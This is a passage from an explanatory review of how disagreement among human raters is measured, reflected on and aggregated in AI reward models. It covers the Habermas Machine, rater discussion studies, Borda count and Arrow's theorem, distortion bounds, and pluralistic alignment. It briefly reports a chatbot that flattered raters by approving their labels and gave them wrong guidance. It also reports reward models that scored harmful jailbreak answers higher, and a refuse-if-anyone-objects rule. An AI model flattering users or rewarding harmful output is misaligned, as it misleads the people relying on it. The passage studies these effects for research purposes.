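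Discussion can also help people understand their disagreement without reducing it. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, uses a measure of this called the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants rate statements about what matters on an issue, then rank the possible policies. For each pair of people, C is the correlation between their ratings and P is the correlation between their rankings. The index is

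DRI = 1 − 2 × (average of |C − P| over all pairs).

Two people who rank policies similarly (P = 0.7) but hardly agree about what matters (C = 0.2) score 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. Two people who disagree equally about both (C = P = −0.6) score 1, the maximum. The second pair disagree more about policy, but their disagreement follows from their different views about what matters.

According to Flechtner, evidence from 19 cases on the scale of citizens' assemblies shows that the index reliably rises in successful deliberations. If raters' scores also rose but their verdicts still differed, carelessness and confusion would be less likely explanations for their disagreement. They could still be disagreeing about facts rather than values, because the statements that participants rate can include factual beliefs.

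Developers can't easily use AI models to simulate such discussions. Flechtner reviews 1,980 discussions, each among five AI agents. The agents began with about a third of the diversity of human assemblies, and their answers then moved further apart, whereas human deliberation typically narrows the spread of answers.

When a disagreement comes from a factual mistake, hearing both sides can help people correct it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims about little-known developments in science and technology. After they read a debate between two AI models, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single AI adviser did not improve their accuracy.

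People or models that discuss a question can also converge on the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues used human and AI judges and also tested panels that deliberated. In the less diverse panels, minority judges who were right gave up the correct answer more often than those who were wrong adopted it. In diverse panels, the opposite happened. On a moral question, where nobody can check the answer, we can't tell from a smaller spread of answers alone whether people found better reasons or just followed the majority.

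### The Habermas Machine

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind led by Michael Henry Tessler published experiments with an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People in Britain wrote their opinions on social and political questions. A language model drafted possible statements for their group, and a reward model predicted how strongly the participants would endorse each draft. Participants then criticized a draft, and the system revised it.

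More than 5,700 people took part. Zaghouani recounts that about 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and that groups were less polarized afterward. The researchers reported similar findings from a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of the UK population.

The 56% shows that people liked how the AI drafted the statements, but not that anyone's opinion changed. The fall in polarization is more relevant because it means participants' stated positions moved closer together. They may have learned something from the other opinions. They may also have softened their answers because they had just helped write a joint statement. If so, their old positions might return within weeks.

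According to Zaghouani, critics often argue that support for a common statement is not enough to measure deliberation, and that participants must also be able to trace and contest how the statement represents them. Flechtner adds that groups can agree on a conclusion without sharing the reasoning behind it. By the same logic, a person can endorse a common statement without changing their mind.

Suppose the raters in the care-home case all endorse the statement "The family should try help at home first, and should not move him without talking to him." A rater who would never override the father's wishes can accept it, and so can one who would move him next month if he fell again. Choosing the drafts that raters are predicted to endorse may even favor wording that doesn't say whether the family should ever override his wishes, since a draft that said so either way would lose one side's support.

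Researchers could find out by privately asking each rater, before and after the discussion, what the chatbot should say if help at home fails. If the raters are still split 75 to 25 afterward, they have agreed on a compromise but their original disagreement remains. If fewer disagree, researchers could ask again a few weeks later to see whether the change lasted.

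## What changes when raters reflect on their own labels?

A rater can change a label without changing any view, because raters apply categories that someone else defined, such as "toxic" or "helpful", and may just have learned what the category covers. In a deliberative poll, by contrast, someone who changes their mind has changed their view of the policy. Researchers have had raters discuss their labels with each other, defend them to a chatbot and explain how their background shaped their labels. Discussion settled some disagreements about what a text says or what a rule means. However, the studies closest to moral judgment did not compare the same raters' labels before and after reflection.

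### What discussion settles

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, recruited 316 raters on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to discuss their disagreements by text chat. In one task, raters judged whether product reviews were sarcastic. Earlier raters had split three to two on these reviews. In the other task, raters judged whether a sentence expressed that a person had lived or died in a certain place. This second task came with official guidelines, and 25 of its 40 sentences had a known right answer.

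The experiment had four stages, which started an hour apart:

1. Each rater labeled ten texts alone and highlighted the evidence.
2. Software formed groups of three with exactly one dissenter per text, and each member explained their label in the chat.
3. The groups returned for a second round of discussion. Each member then privately chose a final label or marked the case "irresolvable", and said what had caused the disagreement.
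4. Members saw each other's final answers and explained why the disagreement had or hadn't ended.

After some people dropped out, the researchers analyzed 308 groups, 206 with two raters against one and 102 with one against one. They counted a disagreement as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same one of the two labels.

Raters resolved some disagreements that arose because one of them had overlooked a detail or misunderstood the task. "We were able to refer to the definition of LivedIn," one participant said. Raters were less likely to resolve disagreements that they attributed to subjectivity, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence in the text. In the researchers' statistical model, a group whose members all called the case subjective had nearly 90% lower odds of resolving it than a group in which nobody did. For each of the other two causes, the odds were about three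 quarters lower.

This suggests that developers could identify lasting disagreements by asking raters what caused them. But these raters named the causes after the discussion, when they already knew how the argument was going. A group may call a question subjective because it is failing to agree. Raters were also poor at predicting disagreement beforehand. Fewer than 1% expected most people to disagree with them, and on the sarcasm task their predictions of which texts would divide people were not significantly better than chance.

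Some of the disagreements that remained after discussion may have come from raters using the word "sarcasm" differently, rather than from different values. Nobody had given them a definition of sarcasm, and after discussion 43% of them blamed an unclear definition, compared with 28% on the factual task. Even so, disagreements about sarcasm were no less likely to be resolved than those about the factual sentences.

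### Chance, pay and the majority

Some of these disagreements would have ended without any discussion, because raters don't always repeat their own judgments. Suppose each rater has a 14% chance of switching labels when asked again, which was the reversal rate for moral dilemmas a week apart. Two raters who disagree will then agree the second time if exactly one of them switches, which has probability

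2 × 0.14 × 0.86 ≈ 24%.

A group split two to one will agree if only the dissenter switches, or if both of the others do and the dissenter doesn't:

0.14 × 0.86² + 0.14² × 0.86 ≈ 12%.

Schaekermann and colleagues found that the odds of resolving a disagreement were about half as high for groups of three as for pairs. They suggested that three people find it harder to communicate and coordinate, but raters switching labels at random would alone produce a gap of about this size.

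The researchers included two small comparison groups that had no discussion. In one, 24 people reconsidered their labels without new information. In the other, 26 people saw who agreed and disagreed with them before reconsidering their labels. Neither group became more accurate on the factual sentences, but raters who discussed the sentences did. This is evidence that the discussion itself helped.

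The improvement may have been small, though. The accuracy measure left out labels that raters changed to "irresolvable", so raters could improve their scores by giving up on cases they would have got wrong. Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, later analyzed the published data and found that the share of correct labels rose only from 47.2% to 48.9%. Their calculation included some labels that needed no discussion, which would make any effect look smaller.

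Schaekermann and colleagues also tested whether groups simply followed the majority. Among 136 groups split two to one, about half adopted the majority's label. The rest either stayed divided or adopted the dissenter's label, and the researchers concluded that their method discouraged groupthink. But the test counts those last two outcomes together. The result would have been the same if 68 groups had adopted the majority's label, 60 had stayed divided and eight had adopted the dissenter's, yet the majority would have won in 68 of the 76 groups that reached agreement. The test shows that many groups did not adopt the majority's label, but it does not show that the dissenters who switched to that label were persuaded.

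Raters also had a financial reason to agree. The researchers promised each group member 50 cents for every case in which the whole group chose the answer experts considered correct, so a dissenter who held out could cost everyone the bonus. With up to ten disputed cases each, a rater could hope to earn up to $5 on top of the $6 for completing all four stages. The expert answer could also be "irresolvable", which reduced the pressure to agree on a label. But few cases had an expert answer, and the researchers ended up paying every group that agreed on one of the two labels. They did not ask the raters again on a later day, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted.

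### Learning a rule is not changing a view

One of the factual sentences says that Alexander Litvinenko died "in his home in London". Most readers would infer that he lived in London, but the instructions told raters not to make inferences from missing information. Whether the sentence "expresses" that he lived there therefore depends on how strictly a rater applies the rule. A rater who learns to apply it more strictly may change the label and still believe that he did.

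Written guidelines can produce agreement in the same way. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) distinguished ambiguous items, which leave individual raters unsure, from disputed items, on which raters disagree. They gave raters more context for ambiguous items, such as the post a comment was replying to. They recruited a new group to judge and discuss the disputed items and write guidelines.

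The researchers tried this with ratings of word similarity and of toxicity in online comments. In the most ambiguous 10% of items, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. In the most disputed 10%, the new guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs but only 11.2% for comments.

The smaller effect on comments would make sense if people disagree about toxicity partly because of their values, since it is easier to define "similar" in guidelines than to settle what people should put up with online. But guidelines for toxicity may also be harder to write well. Raters who agree under a guideline may also still hold different views. Someone who thinks swearing is always toxic can follow a rule that it isn't always toxic, and developers would then see one fewer disagreement in the data.

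When Chen and Zhang added context to all items, disagreement rose by 2.1% for word pairs and 3.5% for comments. Vague items can hide disagreement. For example, some raters who were unsure about the care home may take firm and opposite sides once they learn that the frail father has fallen three times this month.

Chen and Zhang therefore recommend using each remedy only where it fits the problem. In a simulation, this reduced average ambiguity and disagreement among the items that received a remedy. The reduction was not statistically significant when they also included the items that needed neither remedy.

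### A chatbot that asks for reasons

Group discussion is slow and expensive, so Khadar and colleagues replaced the other raters with a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. They instructed it to question people about their reasoning without using outside knowledge. Each of 133 raters labeled one sarcasm text and one factual sentence from the 2018 experiment, discussed both with the chatbot and then labeled them again. The researchers compared the results with those of the earlier human discussions:

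| | Human discussion (Schaekermann and colleagues) | Chatbot (Khadar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm labels that changed | 11.4% | 6.2% |
| Factual labels that changed | 7.6% | 23.8% |
| "Very sure" of the label, before and after | 65.7% → 66.4% | 57.5% → 85.3% |
| Correct factual labels, before and after | 47.2% → 48.9% | 53.5% → 64.8% |

The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different people on different websites, and the human figures include some labels that needed no discussion. The rise in accuracy with the chatbot, from 38 to 46 correct labels out of 71, is also less impressive than it looks. Most of the initial errors came from raters who thought a sentence expressed a relationship when officially it did not, so anything that made raters stricter would have improved their scores.

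The chatbot sometimes made raters stricter by giving them incorrect guidance. It told some that a sentence had to state the relationship explicitly, which was not the rule, and it told one that "Relationship is Not Expressed" was the more accurate label. Of the 31 factual labels that changed between the two categories, 24 changed in the stricter direction. Khadar and colleagues say that such mistakes were rare and that the chatbot more often corrected misunderstandings. But the net gain was only eight correct labels, so even a few such mistakes could account for much of it.

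The rise in confidence is a bigger problem for anyone looking for lasting disagreement. On the sarcasm task, raters became more confident although very few changed their labels. They may have found better reasons for their judgments, but the chatbot's most common type of message was approval of the rater's label. The chatbot encouraged one rater to enter the same label again with "high confidence", and another rater called it "an echo chamber". If it approves the reasoning of two raters who disagree, both may become more confident, which would make their disagreement look more settled than before.

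People may also seek confirmation without a chatbot's help. De Langis and colleagues tracked raters' mouse movements as they chose between two AI answers. Raters reread the answer they went on to choose in 38% of cases and the one they rejected in 25%. Of the raters who reread anything, 74% returned to their chosen answer last. The researchers suggest this was a final check before submitting, though some raters may have chosen an answer because they had just reread it.

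Raters who went back and forth between the two answers disagreed with others more often. This fits the kidney experiments, where people were slower and less consistent on close decisions. Raters who disagreed had read almost the same share of the words as raters who agreed (57% and 58%), so making everyone read more might not reduce disagreement much.

### Reflecting on respect and fairness

Reflection matters most when the label is a moral judgment. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) asked 21 people at the University of Waterloo to judge whether a character in a simple computer world behaved "respectfully". The character collected apples and garbage in a grid of four orchards, each with a different owner. Participants commented on a few examples, and a language model then guessed which features of the behavior mattered to them and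 suggested others to consider. Participants could revise their comments once. The system used the whole conversation to predict each person's judgments, and everyone then labeled the same 50 scenes.

Seven of the 21 participants chose to revise their labels. In interviews, several said their idea of respect had become more complex, in some cases because of the model's suggestions. The researchers counted 12 features that people used in their judgments. One person considered only whether the character stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven features each. Only two people used exactly the same set.

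After this reflection, participants agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.34. Blair and colleagues interpret the disagreement as a fundamental difference in how people understand the value rather than noise. Their data give this some support. Models trained on 30 of one person's labels predicted that person's other labels with 59% accuracy on average, compared with 48% for a single model trained on everyone's labels and 50% for guessing. People therefore seem to have applied their own standards with some consistency, at least within one session.

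But those standards may only be different interpretations of the word "respectful". Participants also labeled the 50 scenes only after talking to the model, so we can't tell whether they agreed more or less before the conversation. The model may have created some of the disagreement by suggesting different features to different people.

The second study had a more plainly moral task. Nine people decided whom a driverless car should endanger when it could not avoid harming someone. Only one went back to revise, and they agreed with each other more than the people judging respect did (a kappa of 0.46). Eight considered the number of casualties, and eight considered whether people were obeying traffic rules. A model trained on everyone's labels predicted individuals' choices about as well as models trained on each person's own labels (77% and 79%). The nine seem to have shared most of their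 standards, but they are too few to show how the wider public would judge.

In the two studies, the system predicted people's labels better by 9 and 12 percentage points after a reflective dialogue than after collecting only their comments. The researchers attribute the improvement to reflection. But the dialogue also gave the system more information about each person, which could have improved its predictions even if nobody's views had become clearer.

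Reflection can also help raters notice facts they had overlooked. In *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026), 30 raters scored the fairness of a job advertisement and a beauty advertisement, then highlighted the passages that had influenced them and explained how their background had shaped their reaction. One woman first called the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual people. The researchers did not ask for a second score, so it is unclear whether she would still have called it fair.

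The explanations also showed that some raters were not judging fairness. The beauty advertisement promised "the flawless fairness you truly deserve", meaning fair skin. One woman wrote that this made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, while another objected that it implied she was not pretty enough. Their scores alone would not have shown that they were answering different questions.

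Raters also drew on different parts of their background for different texts. One cited her gender when judging the job advertisement and her ethnicity when judging the beauty advertisement. This may help explain why fixed demographic traits predict so little of the variation in preference data.

Such explanations should be read with caution because raters were asked, "How did my social identity shape this perception?", which assumes that it did. A rater who had simply disliked the wording of the item might still have come up with an answer. The question put pressure on raters to give a certain kind of reason, though not to agree with other people. Arzberger and colleagues report that some raters avoided the exercise or gave answers for show, while others found it painful to revisit discrimination or uncomfortable to acknowledge their own privilege.

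### Which changes are improvements?

Even if a rater permanently changes a moral label, someone has to decide whether the new label is better. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that preferences alone can't determine this, because they mix values with impulses, social pressure and fads. A person who puts career before relationships makes the same choice whether driven by ambition or by pressure from others. Economists and philosophers have tried to correct for this, for example by counting only the preferences people would have with full information. Edelman and colleagues reply that deciding what counts as full information already requires a judgment about values.

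Proposed "thick models of value" would record the reasons behind a choice as well as the choice itself, to help distinguish changes that people would endorse on reflection from those caused by manipulation or outside pressure. Their proponents acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical.

In 2024, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed a record of people's values called a moral graph. A language model interviews people about what guides them in a difficult situation. Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one value to another would have become wiser, and the graph links the values according to these judgments.

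This could provide evidence of where people expect reflection to lead, which choices between answers cannot. Suppose some raters in the care-home case care most about keeping the father safe, and others about helping him take risks he understands. If even the first group thought that adopting the second group's value would make someone wiser, some of their disagreement might disappear on reflection. If each group thought that adopting the other's value would be a step backward, the disagreement would be more likely to last.

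But raters may not make the changes they call wise. A rater might admire people who let their parents take risks and still choose the safer answer next month. The question also encourages raters to see one value as an improvement on the other, when the two may be equally reasonable. To find out whether these judgments predict real changes, researchers would have to ask the same people to choose between answers again later.

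### Telling steadier raters from closer ones

None of these experiments had raters compare chatbot answers to moral questions, reflect, and then judge the same answers again weeks later. Such a study could randomly divide raters into three groups. One would only judge the answers again, one would first consider arguments and similar cases on their own, and one would first discuss them with other raters. The researchers would need to choose the pairs of answers at random, because the most disputed pairs tend to look less disputed when people judge them again, even without reflection.

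They would also need to measure retest consistency both before and after reflection. In the earlier example of correcting for slips, raters disagreed 40% of the time, but their settled disagreement was about 36%. Suppose that after reflection they disagree only 36% of the time, which looks like progress. But if they now contradict themselves only 5% of the time, down from 14%, their settled disagreement is

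(0.36 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 34%.

Settled disagreement has therefore fallen by only about two percentage points, and the rest of the improvement comes from raters making fewer slips. If two raters had still disagreed 40% of the time after reflection but contradicted themselves only 5% of the time, their settled disagreement would have risen to about 39%, even though the usual agreement figure had not changed.

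## What happens to disagreement when it is turned into one objective?

Most reward models give each answer a single score, so training one on ratings from people who disagree settles their disagreement, even if the developer hasn't thought about how. Combining judgments is a good way to find the better answer when raters disagree because of independent mistakes. But if they have lasting differences in values, the same calculation works like a vote, and the winner can depend on technical choices that few raters or users know about.

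### When averaging is right

Suppose one of two answers is better because the other contains a factual error, and each rater independently notices this 75% of the time. A majority of three raters is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 ≈ 0.84.

A majority vote of nine raters is right about 95% of the time. A reward model can achieve something similar without a vote on every pair. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied "hidden context" in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Hidden context is anything that affects raters' choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. They proved that if hidden context scatters people's opinions of every answer in the same way, a reward model with enough data will generally rank the answers by their average value to people.

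Now suppose neither answer contains an error, and 60% of raters put the frail father's freedom first while 40% put his safety first. A majority of nine randomly chosen raters will side with the larger group 73% of the time, and a majority of 101 will do so about 98% of the time. Adding raters identifies the larger group more reliably, but the larger group need not have the better answer. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. They argue that the usual way of fitting reward models suits people who are all estimating one truth with some error, but that when people have different values, researchers should judge a method by whether it meets basic standards of fairness and consensus.

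### A reward model as a vote

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that a standard reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count, which scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. This result holds when the data is unlimited, all pairs are sampled equally, and the model can give each answer any score.

Suppose a chatbot could give the daughter three answers. Answer A accepts her father's refusal to move, B suggests trying help at home for a month, and C recommends moving him now. Of the raters, 51% put his freedom first and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 49% put his safety first but would try help at home before moving him, so they rank them B, C, A. If each answer meets each of the others once, the expected numbers of wins are:

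- A: 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02
- B: 0.49 + 1.00 = 1.49
- C: 0.49 + 0 = 0.49

B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to B and A to C.

This happens because fitting adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted chance against any opponent, so the scores must follow the same order as the wins. Solving the Bradley–Terry equations for this example puts B 0.71 above A, and A 0.80 above C. The totals then match, but the predictions for individual pairs are far off:

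| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 49% | 67% |
| A over C | 51% | 69% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Later training would amplify the mistake about A and B. With the penalty weight of 0.1 from the earlier example, this training would multiply the starting odds of B against A by about 1,200.

Many people would still think B is the fairest result, since nobody ranks it last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that the Borda count favors broadly acceptable answers over ones with narrower but stronger support. The classic criticism is that this rewards bland answers. A developer who believes in majority rule would choose A, and the preference data doesn't show which idea of fairness is right.

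The outcome also depends on C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A beats B by 51 to 49. C could be just a clumsy paraphrase of B that everyone likes slightly less than B. Both groups' rankings would stay the same, so adding the paraphrase would make B win. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, and Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang have proved that standard reward models are sensitive to such near-copies. They also proposed a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others.

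How developers prepare the data can change the winner. Many keep only the majority's choice on each pair before fitting the reward model. A then wins two comparisons, B one and C none, so A comes first. Ranking options by the number of comparisons they win is known as the Copeland rule. Here, merging the labels decides whether the chatbot defers to the father or proposes a compromise, even though it looks like routine data cleaning.

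Using only one rater per pair doesn't avoid the problem. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF respects majorities if a single rater labels each comparison, but the majority on each pair is then one person. If three different raters judged the three pairs, A would win both of its comparisons only 26% of the time. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this method still has an implicit reward and no theory of whose preferences count.

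### Why no rule is neutral

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can have every property one might want. He considered methods that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. He also required that the group prefer A to B whenever everyone does, and that its ranking of A and B depend only on how individuals rank those two. The only methods that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts one person's strict preferences. The Borda count avoids dictatorship by not meeting the last condition, so adding C can change the order of A and B.

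Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, show how much the choice of rule can matter. In their example, 23 people rank three options. Four people rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. Three well-known rules then produce three different winners:

| Rule | How it works here | Winner |
|---|---|---|
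| Borda count | Two points for a first place and one for a second give C 25, B 24 and A 20 | C |
| Instant runoff | C has the fewest first places and drops out, then A beats B by 12 to 11 | A |
| Ranked pairs | Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the rule ignores the narrowest of these, A over B | B |

Conitzer and colleagues conclude that developers should choose and justify a rule openly instead of inheriting one from their training software. They don't argue that any one rule is best. They also want developers to justify who gives feedback, in what form, and by what criteria.

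Voting rules can also reward dishonesty. In the care-home example, the 51% who want A could pretend to prefer C to B. B's expected wins would fall to 0.98 and C's would rise to 1.00, so A would come first with 1.02. Every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards this kind of lying. Paid raters with no stake in the result have little reason to lie, but campaigners could do so if a company trained its model on feedback from the public.

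### When a reward model overrules everyone

Ge and colleagues studied reward models that score each answer by a weighted sum of its features. They proved that common ways of fitting these models don't guarantee that the result will respect even a preference that all raters share.

Their proof can be adapted to the care home by scoring each answer on deference to the father and on gentleness. Suppose the first answer scores 2 for deference and 1 for gentleness, the second scores 1 on both, and the third scores 0 on both. Sixty percent of the raters like both qualities but care three times as much about gentleness as about deference. The other 40% want less deference and don't care about gentleness. Every comparison then splits 60 to 40 in favor of the more deferential answer. Deference alone explains these results, so the reward model gives deference a positive weight and gentleness a weight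 of zero.

Now someone adds a new version of the third answer that is very slightly less deferential and gentler by half that amount. Everyone prefers it to the old version, the 60% because it is gentler and the 40% because it defers less, but the reward model scores it lower. If the change is small enough, refitting the model with the new version included doesn't fix this, because comparisons between very different answers influence the weights much more.

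Ge and colleagues call the principle that fails here Pareto optimality. The methods they studied also fail a second principle, pairwise majority consistency, which requires the model to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair whenever it can. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both principles, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a practical method that violates them less often than Bradley–Terry fitting on both artificial and real data.

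A reward model that could give any score to any answer would respect unanimous preferences. Real reward models fall between that and a weighted sum of fixed features, since they have to score answers no rater has seen but can learn their own features. Later work showed that models richer than weighted sums can also fail to respect unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, so the results don't establish how often a working reward model contradicts unanimous raters.

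### Choices don't show how much people care

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant costs each of these users one point of benefit and that they make up 80% of the total, while each of the other 20% gains 20 points. The average effect is

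0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2,

so mentioning the grant does much more good than harm. But 80% of comparisons favor leaving it out, and a reward model would learn to do so. If the low-income students gained only one point each, the average would be −0.6, but the comparisons would be exactly the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such data, however much of it there is.

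They also showed that an answer's Borda count equals its average percentile in people's own rankings. So if a student's first choice is a grant that decides whether they can afford college, and someone else's first choice is a favorite joke, the two choices count equally.

Asking one rater the same question many times might show roughly how strongly they feel, because people waver more on close choices. But a rater may choose bullet points every time without caring much about them. Raters can also say that an answer is "much better" or only "slightly better", but they may use these words differently. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using how quickly people choose, since strong preferences tend to produce fast decisions. In the kidney experiments, people did take longer over the choices they wavered on. But when raters compare chatbot answers,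 the time they take also depends on how long the answers are and how fast the raters read.

Even a perfect measure of how strongly people feel would not settle how much influence strong feelings should have. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Giving stronger feelings more influence would also reward raters for exaggerating.

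### How much average welfare can training lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much benefit people could lose because of this missing information. They assume that each person gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from every answer, and chooses between answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, with k times that benefit as the score. A larger k means that people more reliably choose the answer that is better for them. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit that any permitted model could achieve to the average benefit that the method's model achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people could be getting half the average benefit they might have had.

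If people choose the worst possible answer over the best possible one only 1% of the time, k is about 4.6. Gölz and colleagues proved that when each person contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k) ≈ 2.3.

Suppose that 19% of people get a benefit of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer. The other 81% get nothing from A and 0.1 from every other answer. The first group nearly always chooses A, while the second cares much less and chooses against A only 61% of the time. Every comparison therefore splits about evenly, and the data don't distinguish A from the other answers. Yet A's average benefit is 0.19, while that of each other answer is 0.08. If A is one of 100 answers, any method that relies only on these comparisons is unlikely to pick it and will usually achieve less than half the possible benefit.

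RLHF gives a weaker guarantee. Without a limit on drift from the starting model, its distortion for this value of k is between 2.3 and 5.5. With a limit, it can grow exponentially with k. Suppose answer A is mildly useful to almost everyone and answer B is very useful to a tiny minority, but raters mostly compare each of them with answer C, which most people like best. A and B both usually lose to C, but B gets a higher score than A because the minority reliably chooses it, so it wins slightly more often. If the starting model almost never gives C, the limit on drift prevents it from learning to give C much more often. Training then favors B over A, although A would do far more good.

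These results are worst cases, not estimates of what any existing chatbot loses. At least one alternative to a single reward reaches the 2.3 limit in every setting that Gölz and colleagues studied. Their model also assumes that benefits to different people can be compared on one scale and that people who waver between answers care less about the choice. The second assumption is questionable because someone may consistently prefer bullet points without caring much about them. Gölz and colleagues add that serving a diverse population requires a high average benefit, but that a high average isn't enough because some people may still do badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) extends the analysis to groups.

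### Effects on trained models

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested what happens when one reward model is trained on choices based on two standards. They used an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained one reward model on each half of the data and a third on both halves, without information about which standard each choice was based on. They then checked whether the models scored a harmful answer above a safe one in response to "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot.

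| Labels used in training | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreed with raters on which answer was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model followed neither standard consistently. It favored the harmful answer a quarter of the time, while a model trained on the harmlessness labels alone almost never did. The developers caused this conflict by giving raters different instructions, so they could have avoided the problem by recording which instructions applied to each label. When raters bring different standards of their own, there is usually no record of which standard each rater used.

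*Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang and colleagues, measured how reward models score pairs of answers that divide people. One model predicted helpfulness on HelpSteer2's five-point scale. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most called the pair a tie, and 1.34 when raters strongly preferred opposite answers. The gap for strongly divided pairs was therefore much closer to the gap for an agreed winner than to the gap for a tie. The researchers also tested whether a small gap could identify strongly divided pairs. For ordinary reward models, this method did slightly worse than guessing, even when the models were trained on every rater's label instead of the majority's.

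A large gap in scores between two answers that divide raters isn't always a mistake, since three out of four raters may strongly prefer the same answer. But a developer who looks only at the scores can't tell which answers a substantial minority would reject.

The same problem affects evaluation, because developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others. Zhang and colleagues found that such a judge picked a winner in 76% of the MultiPref pairs that strongly divided raters, compared with 73% of the pairs on which raters agreed. They also used a reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a collection of real user requests. For 21 of these, some AI models helped and others refused, and the judge always preferred the answer that helped. A model whose developer had deliberately made it cautious in such cases would have scored worse.

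These experiments tested reward models and judges, not chatbots trained with them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reviews other research that found such training can make a model's answers less varied and amplify majority views, an effect called preference collapse.

### The case for a single objective

A chatbot has to say something to the daughter. Presenting both sides and declining to advise her are also answers, and some raters will object to them. Offering several models has drawbacks too. Conitzer and colleagues note that it may divide people unnecessarily, that a government may need one system for all its citizens, and that AI systems with competing goals may come into conflict.

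There is also a mathematical argument, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a group whose members have the same factual beliefs and consistent preferences among all outcomes, including gambles. If the group's decisions are equally consistent and follow any preference all members share, they must maximize a weighted sum of the members' benefits. Harsanyi thought the weights should be equal, because someone who didn't know which member they would be should consider each equally likely.

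The theorem doesn't support standard reward models, because they don't compute this sum. In the Pell Grant example, adding up benefits with equal weights favors mentioning the grant, but the Borda count favors leaving it out. The theorem also requires everyone to be able to compare all outcomes, which a rater torn between honesty and kindness may be unable to do.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that raters' labels are often not the kind of preferences Harsanyi had in mind. Developers usually ask raters whether an answer meets a standard, such as being harmless, not what would benefit them personally. This suggests a different defense of a single objective. People with different values might agree on what a good assistant should do, as they can for a good nurse or judge, and preference data would then help the model learn that shared standard. But the people affected would first have to agree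 on the standard, and averaging labels can't show that they have.

A single policy can also follow a rule other than averaging. Zhang and colleagues mention refusing a request if any user thinks the model should. This rule is consistent and protects minorities who would be outvoted under averaging, but it also lets one very cautious person block an answer that everyone else needs.

Some minority views should have no influence. Suppose 10% of raters want the chatbot to help the daughter trick her father into signing the care-home papers. Few people would want a model to give this advice sometimes just to represent those raters. Averaging would probably override them, but it would override the low-income students in the same way, and it wouldn't protect the father if most raters approved of the trick. Preference data alone can't show which minority views should be excluded, so a developer who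 excludes one has to give some other reason, such as the father's right not to be deceived.

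## How can training keep disagreement, and when should it?

Developers can train a model to retain some of the disagreement among raters instead of reducing it to a single score. Methods for doing this are called pluralistic alignment. Each method assumes something about why raters disagree, and if that assumption is wrong, the model can learn carelessness or indecision as if it were a viewpoint.

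### Three aims for a pluralistic model

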